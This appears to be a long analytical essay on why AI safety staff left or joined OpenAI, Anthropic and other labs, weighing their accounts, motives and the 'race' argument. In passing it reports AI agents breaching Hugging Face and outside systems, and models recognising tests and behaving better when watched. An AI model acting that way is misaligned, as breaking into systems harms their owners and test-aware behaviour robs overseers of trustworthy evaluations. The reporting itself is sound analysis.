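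She described how her opinion of OpenAI changed. She had once believed that she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would cause, but slowly realised that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer. Her standard for what OpenAI owed its users may have stayed the same throughout her time there.

The following month Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations since November 2024, resigned over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). She thought that surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons acting without human approval deserved more deliberation than the company had given them. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her complaint that the decision was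 rushed resembles what safety researchers say about launches, although hers concerned a contract. Neither she nor Hitzig resigned over catastrophic risk, as some other employees did.

### David Robinson: the job and the essay

David Robinson published the essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

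Robinson is not a programmer. The journalist Josh Marshall explains in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a commentary for Talking Points Memo, that Robinson's team was the link between the people who built the models and the interested public, and wrote up what a model did and what might go wrong with it. The Chinese AI outlet 新智元 adds in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that he had been a visiting scientist at Cornell University and had taught at Apple's internal university. In his job at OpenAI, he saw one launch after another from the same position, as few of the company's critics have. But his reports relied on other people's tests and could be no better than those results.

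Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI had grown quickly and lost many of its earlier staff, so few of his colleagues can have seen first-hand how it handled a launch in early 2023. Newcomers would have taken the current pace as normal.

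#### Why trial and error might stop working

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, which he described as trial and error under another name. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and a later case in which monitoring raised an alarm but didn't automatically stop the model.

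The claim that failures will happen periodically is plausible. If each launch has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. A company can tolerate those odds only if the damage isn't permanent, as when a failure causes a week of embarrassment and can be fixed in software.

The essay's argument depends mainly on whether that day is close. Robinson relied on Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation a few weeks earlier. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, Christiano had written of a real risk that rapidly advancing AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, developers have to get things nearly right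 the first time. Readers who think Christiano is wrong about the risk can accept everything else Robinson says about trial and error and still prefer that approach.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. But both industries learned a great deal from accidents. Investigators still examine crashed aircraft to find out what to change, and the American nuclear industry overhauled its training after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. These examples show that an industry can add strong protections around trial and error, which is much of what Robinson was asking for, but not that it can avoid trial and error altogether. The worst accident that airports and power plants have to plan for is also smaller than the one he fears.

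He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built substantially more capable systems. He wrote that the industry's ways of measuring whether models share human values are "coarse". 爱范儿 also reports his point that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave better, a problem that an extra week of testing would do little to solve.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version and pausing to watch for misuse before it released the next. Brundage took part in that decision and defends the method, which he regards as an early case of iterative deployment. OpenAI used the same term for the practice Robinson criticized, in which, by his account, staff rushed from one launch to the next.

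#### Colleagues from aviation and nuclear power

Robinson wrote that during his time at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague" with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. His firsthand account covers only the people he met, and a company with thousands of employees might have had someone with such experience elsewhere. But he helped write the framework for severe risks and worked on 12 safety reports, so he would probably have met any such person who had a major part in launch decisions.

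The importance of the missing experience is harder to judge. Constantin quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies do not know how to work this carefully, "but other people do". Those people know about independent checks, reporting near misses and designing systems that survive an operator's mistake. They don't know how to tell whether a language model is hiding its intentions. Nuclear safety doesn't involve this problem, because a reactor doesn't behave better when an inspector is present. Hiring these people could improve OpenAI's procedures considerably without solving it.

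Robinson linked the hiring to a wider problem with the culture. According to 爱范儿's summary, he argued that Silicon Valley owed its success to extreme self-confidence, while handling a dangerous technology calls for humility. This argument is the hardest part of the essay to check. He described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but wrote that the company was still "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

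#### Too busy to object

He also wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for fundamental changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, let alone make them.

The pressure Robinson describes came from the schedule. Staff who never get a free afternoon to write down what they would change can be kept from raising concerns without anyone threatening them. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, since Robinson's colleagues might have known that they agreed with one another and still been unable to stop. It also differs from the normalisation of deviance, because he noticed the problem. But a team with no time to question its methods would struggle to notice if its standards were slipping.

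He wrote that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company and are a large part of getting this right. He had also argued that the debate should go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to culture. These views are compatible if he meant that staff can't slow the schedule by themselves, and that a company would make time for a slower culture once someone outside gave it a reason not to rush. According to Talking Points Memo, he argued in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that government regulation was necessary. Kroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about firms whose commercial interests conflict with safety.

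#### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, responded that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Bot Mutiny, he said the company was tightening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and monitoring models in real time to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

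In the same week, OpenAI had shelved a planned launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed internal safety tests, as Constantin notes. An organisation indifferent to safety would have released it. But this doesn't answer Robinson's complaint about pace, because a company can refuse a bad launch and still leave its staff too little time before each one. In the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny, Pusateri didn't dispute the remark about aviation and nuclear experience or the description of people sprinting. Most of the improvements he listed responded to problems OpenAI had already found, which is what Robinson had said the company does.

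#### The PR firm and the shares

Robinson disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone". A week later he repeated on American public radio that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The firm may help explain why he reached so many people in so few days, and perhaps why his phrases were so quotable. Hiring it does not affect the truth of what he said about whether he had ever met a colleague from the nuclear industry.

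According to 新智元, he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September, 23 days before the essay appeared. He may have made a quick decision to leave, or he may have kept doing his job while he made up his mind.

爱范儿 reports that readers on the technology forum Hacker News were mostly hostile. One commenter joked that Robinson had earned enough from AI to speak freely about it. Someone on X proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would be useful information. If Robinson still held a large stake when he published, he was criticising a company whose success would make him richer. If he had sold it, he had less to lose by speaking, but also less reason to hold back anything he believed. His defenders answered that only people with money can afford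 to speak out in the United States, and that having money doesn't make what they say false.

### The clearest report of a changed mind

Robinson told Klein that when he joined OpenAI in 2023, he was sceptical both of triumphant claims about AI and of predictions of doom. After three years, he said, he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong. Among these former employees, he gives the clearest account of changing his view of the danger while working at OpenAI, though news reports on his essay largely left this out.

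Even this is a change in the tester's belief about the danger rather than in her standard. She might always have wanted testing to take as long as the risk deserved. Eight days could then be enough for a model that can only write poetry but far too short for one that can break into hospitals. Robinson seems to have reasoned similarly. He thought the company was using a familiar method on more dangerous systems, so the same amount of care was no longer enough.

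Marshall, who doubts that the idea of alignment makes much sense, had a different explanation for Robinson's change of mind. He thought it would be hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and he heard some of OpenAI's in the way Robinson talked about intelligence and rogue behaviour. If he was right, absorbing those assumptions made Robinson more worried, because fear of powerful AI is part of OpenAI's culture as well as a reason people criticise the company. But Robinson had also spent those years reading test results that Marshall had never seen, so his change of mind probably came from both his colleagues' assumptions and the evidence.

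### Motives, rivals and blind spots

Eleven days after his posts about OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. He took up much the same research there, which is consistent with his complaint about OpenAI's support for it. The move also gave him a professional interest in Anthropic being seen as the safer company. The others did not go straight to a competitor, but several had another reason to leave or later did work that benefited from their criticism.

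| Person | After OpenAI | Other motives | Hard to see from their post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | Had lost a dispute over resources for his own team | Whether other teams' safety work was also short of support |
| Miles Brundage | Independent research, then an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies | Wanted to publish freely; his institute needs companies to accept audits | The daily details of testing |
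| Richard Ngo | Independent research | His manager had left; he wanted more collaborators | What had happened among OpenAI's leaders, which he said he still didn't know |
| Steven Adler | Writing about AI safety | Needs readers for his work | Anything the company did after November 2024 |
| Zoë Hitzig | Academic and public writing | Disagreed with the business strategy | How advertising will change once revenue depends on it |
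| David Robinson | Public campaign for stronger safeguards | Possible gains or losses on shares | Whether the test results he received were complete |

None of these motives makes a statement false. They matter most for judgements about culture, because readers have to trust the speaker's sense of proportion, and much less for claims such as a shortage of computing power, which OpenAI's records could confirm or disprove.

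The accounts also agree more in tone than in content. Leike thought products had pushed safety aside, while Adler feared competition between companies. Hitzig worried about what advertising would do to OpenAI's promises, and Robinson about a method the company had used for years. These complaints could all be true, but they concern different problems, so they don't confirm one another as four accounts of the same event would.

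None of the six clearly describes coming to accept less care at OpenAI than they would have accepted before. This would be awkward to admit in a resignation letter, because a reader might ask which launches the writer had helped approve in the meantime. Another, simpler reason is that an employee who had grown comfortable with eight days of testing would have little cause to resign over it and would probably still work there.

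## Accounts by people who left Anthropic and other companies

Many of the employees who left OpenAI over safety went on to research, write or campaign. A group that left in 2020 founded a competitor, Anthropic, because they wanted a higher safety standard than they expected OpenAI to keep and thought they could hold their own company to it. People have since resigned from Anthropic too, though those who criticize it don't complain that their colleagues ignored the danger.

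### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that he gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands in 2019, while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Amodei's top demand was that OpenAI keep the merge-and-assist clause in its charter, a promise to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. *OpenAI #16*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, includes the main passages from the article.

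Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember this.

Dario Amodei set out his safety standards in order of importance while he still worked at OpenAI, whereas people who resign usually describe theirs afterwards. He most wanted OpenAI to promise that it would give up the race and merge with another company at the moment when winning would matter most. He then started Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. This is consistent with his demand, because a promise to merge is worth little without a trusted partner, and he had stopped trusting Altman. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote. His notes also describe Altman accusing him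 and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, of plotting a coup. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Much of this account comes from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could confirm the part about mergers.

In an earlier dispute that ended differently, OpenAI executives discussed making governments compete to fund the company, but abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, said the aim was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which governments would feel it was dangerous not to pay. Greg Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan. But Hedley, who was there, thought Altman always cared more about losing staff than about possibly causing a war. If so, the employees had the bargaining power that Hirschman's theory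 predicts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more general reason for founding Anthropic. He writes that a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's AI, because other developers would adopt its safety methods and compete with it for the best staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

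### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a footnoted two-page letter. He had joined in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He led one research team and did not have the final say on releases, although Tech Brew called him a "safety lead".

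Sharma's letter is best known for his warning that the world is "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI is only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, a digest of Landymore's article.

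He was describing a gap between what people at Anthropic believe and what they do, but in those sentences he doesn't name the source of the pressure or a decision it changed. He could have meant a rushed launch, or a researcher dropping a slow project for an urgent one. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", so he may never explain what he meant.

### Jacob Coxon's comparison of two companies

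Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He had started at OpenAI and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He was now leaving the industry, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence.

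He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but, as Nolan reports, were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he knew OpenAI much better. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for just four months, which leaves about two years and eight months at OpenAI. He was at Anthropic during a summer when both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he said that conversations about the big risks had become more frequent in recent months. Some of the contrast he noticed may therefore have come from the events of that summer rather than from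 differences between the companies. OpenAI also had people who took the stakes seriously. Two days before Coxon's posts, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Some news reports overstated Coxon's authority. ABC News called him a former safety researcher, but his job was to help make models more capable. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) also implied that he had spent all three years at Anthropic. He did have first-hand experience of how the models behaved, and told Axios it was "just a daily fact" of the work that the models detected when someone was testing them.

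He was also less critical of Anthropic's conduct than his posts suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". According to The Straits Times, he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. CTech reports that he thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might eventually be necessary.

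Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still have been mistaken.

Coxon had evidently prepared the announcement with reporters. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the first post. By 13 September the announcement had 169 million views, compared with about one million for Sharma's letter.

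*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) asks whether Coxon could have done more good by staying and raising his concerns inside Anthropic. He had been a researcher there for four months and probably had little influence over its strategy. But he had also written that executives soften their language for the press and express their fears in private, and his former colleagues could confirm or deny that.

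### The colleagues who agreed with him

More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). This time, current employees publicly supported it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He stressed that current models pose a low risk, but he was concerned about AI systems helping to build ever more capable successors.

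Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. It is high but not eccentric. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that losing control of AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, though that question did not set a ten-year limit.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

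Marks's impression that his more senior colleagues worry more about the danger is some evidence against the idea that years inside a company simply make people complacent. But it is only his impression, and seniority is not the same as length of service. The pattern may be a selection effect, since Anthropic's founders were worried before they founded it. Senior staff may also have seen more alarming evidence. Early hires hold some of the largest fortunes in Anthropic's shares. That evidently hasn't stopped senior people from believing in the danger, but money could still influence what they think the company should do about it.

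paddo reports that Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private opinion once others have gone first. This is different from pluralistic ignorance. Coxon told ABC News that staff talked about the big risks perhaps twice a week, wherever they were in the company, so they already knew that their colleagues were worried. They were revealing it to outsiders.

Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's account of what staff believe and how far alignment research has got, but neither agreed that Anthropic should stop. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim compares Anthropic with its rivals, whereas Coxon thought the whole industry fell short. The spokesperson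 also said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, who thought that Amodei was accepting Coxon's account of the problem in order to keep control of the solution. Coxon, however, told ABC News that the proposal was "great" and "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. They still disagreed about whether a ban might be needed, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training.

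### Testing the race argument

Coxon heard the race argument from his colleagues, and Anthropic relied on it in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The argument starts from the belief that a technology is extremely dangerous and ends with a decision to build it. To get there, a company needs all of these premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this company does.
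2. Whoever took this company's place at the front would be less careful.
3. A careful leader makes a catastrophe much less likely.
4. The company doesn't make the race so much faster that the extra danger outweighs the benefit of its care.
5. The company will remain careful under competition.
6. The competitors can't agree to slow down together.

Amodei disputes part of this picture. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, and that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. But in the same essay he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That argument relies on the first two premises.

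Several companies are trying to build powerful AI, so it is easy to believe that somebody will. Anthropic has some evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, since its safety framework scored highest in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, though that covered only written promises. But the relevant comparison is with the company that would take its place. If that company were nearly as careful, Anthropic would achieve little by staying at the front.

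Hubinger's reply weakens the argument that having a careful company in the lead makes a catastrophe much less likely. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a careful company can find more of the warning signs, but it can avoid the danger only by stopping. It may then lose the lead that was supposed to make everyone safer. The argument therefore works best for a company that is far enough ahead to pause, or that can persuade the others to stop too.

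Competition could cancel the benefit of a company's care, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careless company, leading alone, has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would have a 12 per cent chance. If the careful company joins the race and each is equally likely to lead, the average risk falls to (12 + 20) ÷ 2, or 16 per cent. Now suppose that competition makes both cut their testing, which adds five percentage points to each company's risk. The average becomes (17 + 25) ÷ 2, or 21 per cent. The careful company is still the safer of the two, but the risk is higher than if it had stayed out. The same would be true of any increase above four points.

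If the careful company were certain to lead, it could add nearly eight points of risk and still do more good than harm. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to try harder to win, which is likely to increase the danger.

Coxon doubted that a company could stay careful while racing its rivals. He had seen no lapse at Anthropic, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But a company can make such sacrifices for years and then stop when a rival gets ahead.

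By the autumn of 2026, it had become harder to argue that competitors can't agree to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as suggesting that companies might have to pace development so that society has time to prepare. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Welcoming a proposal doesn't commit them to following it, however, and Amodei thinks that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without help from governments. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning.

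In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. A company that truly expects a high chance of extinction faces a slightly different choice, because it would rather slow down if it could be sure its rivals were slowing down too. Such companies mainly need a way to check on one another, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to provide it. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would still have to be forced to slow down.

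### Why each company can believe it

People at several companies can sincerely believe that nobody else is as careful, though this can be true of only one company. They see their own colleagues worrying and trying to do the right thing, but they know their rivals mostly from products, accidents and former employees. Anthropic has many people who left rivals, including founders who remember being told that a clause in front of them didn't exist.

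Movement between companies strengthens the impression. A researcher who decides that a competitor is more careful can move there, as Leike and Coxon did. Those who stay are therefore more likely to think well of their employer, even if nobody has persuaded them to.

The same reasoning also helped create the competitors. In Mowshowitz's summary of the New Yorker article, Altman persuaded Musk to support OpenAI by arguing that Google shouldn't be the one to build AI. Anthropic's founders later came to distrust OpenAI. Both times, people who thought the existing leader was too careless, and who may have been right, started another company and so added a competitor.

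### Knowing the danger and accepting it

Coxon's comparison suggests that people who take a danger seriously may not insist on stricter precautions. For example, the tester with the eight-day schedule might move to a company where everyone talks about extinction over lunch, and find that her new colleagues also test for eight days because they expect a rival to test for five. They would be basing their standard on the rival's practice rather than on the danger. If they became more worried, they might test for longer, but they might also decide that it was even more important to beat the rival.

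If Coxon is right about both companies, they need different remedies. Better information about the risks could raise the standard at a company whose staff haven't taken in the stakes, but it might change little at one whose staff already understand them. An enforceable agreement with competitors would help the second company more. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop". More evidence of danger might not settle that question for him.

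The computer scientist Newport thinks extinction is much less likely than Hubinger does, but he would impose a stricter rule on one kind of agent than the companies follow. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants companies to stop developing agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and no human supervision for days at a time. He argues that they could stop with almost no loss of revenue, and he suspects that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

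Coxon didn't claim that Anthropic tests less carefully than OpenAI, and none of this shows that it does. A company that worries about the risks may well take more precautions than one that doesn't, but still too few.

Coxon and Hubinger also had different jobs, which may explain why they agreed about the danger but disagreed about staying. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his leaving slightly reduced the effort going into the race. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose an alignment researcher but could keep building at the same speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, and the right response might depend on what that work was.

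### Google, xAI and Meta

Former employees of Google, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have played a smaller part in this debate. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who resigned from Google in 2023. According to the commentator Doyle, he later put the odds that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. That estimate is about AI in general, not how carefully Google tests its models. Axios mentions other researchers who resigned from Google over safety, and contrasts them with Coxon because they left after years of work, presumably with their shares vested.

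At xAI, the co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within two days of each other in February 2026, by which time half of the founding team had gone. Tech Brew describes their farewells as amicable, though Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Ba expected 2026 to be the most consequential year yet for the future of the species, but this was a prediction about AI, not a complaint about xAI. The amicable farewells and the loss of half the founders are both weak evidence of whether xAI's safety culture was healthy. Meta's staff appear in the record mainly because some of its senior researchers signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development.

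The difference in attention may come more from what the companies promised than from how they behave. OpenAI told its early recruits that it would put safety before speed, and some programmers took large pay cuts to work there. Anthropic has attracted staff with its responsible practices. People who joined for those reasons and felt let down can judge the company by its own promises, and reporters want to hear from them. An engineer who joined Meta to improve its apps might have the same worries, but fewer people would ask why she left.

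## Accounts by people who stayed, joined or left on good terms

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had founded a company, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo. He had no quarrel with OpenAI, but he found it hard to go from founder to employee and wanted a fresh start. He thought the quality of the work might one day draw him back. French-Owen (2025) wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* to describe what working there felt like. Willison (2025), a blogger, wrote that he hadn't seen the post's details about OpenAI's culture anywhere else.

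### A year at OpenAI

French-Owen thought safety was "more of a thing" at OpenAI than people who read its critics might guess. He said many people worked on it, mostly on what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as power-seeking models or an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

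Leike and Robinson mostly feared the kind of danger that French-Owen called theoretical. OpenAI may have made a large safety effort, as he says, but put too little of it into controlling much more capable systems, as they say. Some of these risks have become less theoretical since he wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. The company said that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

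French-Owen helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which launched seven weeks after the first lines of code. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, and his newborn woke him at 5:30. He calls the launch one of the highlights of his career. Robinson, who was at OpenAI throughout that year, thought the constant sprinting kept staff from fixing the culture. Both agree about the pace, but French-Owen was building a product, while Robinson was writing up what might go wrong with new models. French-Owen describes in some detail what his team built, but doesn't say how anyone tested whether it was safe.

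Their teams may also have differed greatly. French-Owen wrote that some teams sprinted all the time while others kept a steadier pace, and that there was "no single OpenAI experience". The company was so secretive that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and it restricted access to some internal discussions. He could easily have missed both good safety work and serious problems.

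In his year there, OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and by the end he was among the longest-serving 30 per cent. He thought that people who had been there longer were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a non-profit working for the public good. If time inside the company made people more commercial, one would expect the reverse. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since the veterans had joined a research lab, while many of the newer engineers came from Meta to work for the maker of ChatGPT.

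French-Owen also warned against assuming drama behind every departure. He attributed about 70 per cent of leaders' exits to the company's growth, which had made nearly all their jobs very different from what they were two or three years before. The figure is a guess, but the explanation is plausible and is a reason not to count every resignation as a protest.

### Safety work that outsiders don't see

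French-Owen said most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and thought the company should release more of it. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the company's alignment team similarly recalled finding more safety research than expected on joining. Much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and few OpenAI researchers used LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study AI risk. The team therefore started its own blog.

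The two accounts support each other quite well, because a product engineer and an alignment researcher would have seen different parts of the company. But both compared the company with what they had expected. Someone who has read mostly criticism of OpenAI may expect very little, so a pleasant surprise doesn't show that the company does enough.

A researcher's list of publications can also give a false impression of how easy it was to publish. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to study the security of AI models at Anthropic. He wrote that outsiders might think he had been publishing without difficulty, but he had managed it only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules. He believed that researchers should normally share what they learn about flaws in AI models, and should write it up without promotional language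 or legal hedging. By his account, DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and getting papers approved had become much harder.

Carlini praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He gave his colleagues a fuller explanation than he gave the public, including ways to improve the approval process, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing the details. Readers can therefore infer little from his friendly public tone about how serious his complaints were.

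### Why safety researchers take the jobs

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI largely to help build an alignment team there. After leaving, he argued in a comment on *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply* that even if alignment wasn't extremely hard, it might fail because people did a poor job when it mattered most. He thought a team that had practised on the best models and earned its colleagues' trust would do better. If alignment turned out to be very hard, he argued, the company would still need such a team to test and adopt new ideas.

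*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, explains how safety research comes to affect products. Outsiders have to hope that someone at the company reads their work, believes it and changes a model because of it. Insiders have a manager whose job is to persuade the decision-makers, although the writer warns that this doesn't always work. They can also study unreleased models and run experiments that need more computing power than most outsiders can afford.

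But a company can decide how much of that computing power its safety researchers get. When Christiano wrote his comment, Jan Leike was running the team Christiano had helped to start. Leike later resigned, complaining that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power. One reader of *Reasons for and against* also thought people exaggerated the benefits of a company's equipment, saying that it makes very large experiments possible but small ones more annoying.

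Some important ideas also begin outside the companies. Redwood Research, an independent organisation, pioneered AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to, and the companies adopted it later. This is a case for outside research, but it also supports Christiano's point that a company needs people who can recognise a good idea and use it.

Carlini joined Anthropic partly because he wanted to influence the design of models before their release. He could also leave after two months without hurting anyone else, whereas founding a non-profit would have committed him for two or three years. He spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff, from founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they cared about the same safety problems as he did. He admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances about his work that another recruit might not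 get.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. He had spent nearly seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thought that nobody had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build it yet.

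He took the job thinking it might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, partly because his background suited him to working on Claude's character. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance. He considered it unusually likely to do useful things that leading companies are well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the most capable models and sharing evidence of danger. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that the comparison also depends on what its staff would be doing instead. He didn't treat this judgment as decisive, because he thought a person could do good work even at a company that was harmful overall.

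One reader complained that the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Carlsmith was wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic making large commercial sacrifices. He thought it might at some point have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. So he based his case for joining mainly on the value of his own work. Someone who expected less from that work could accept most of his premises and still refuse the job.

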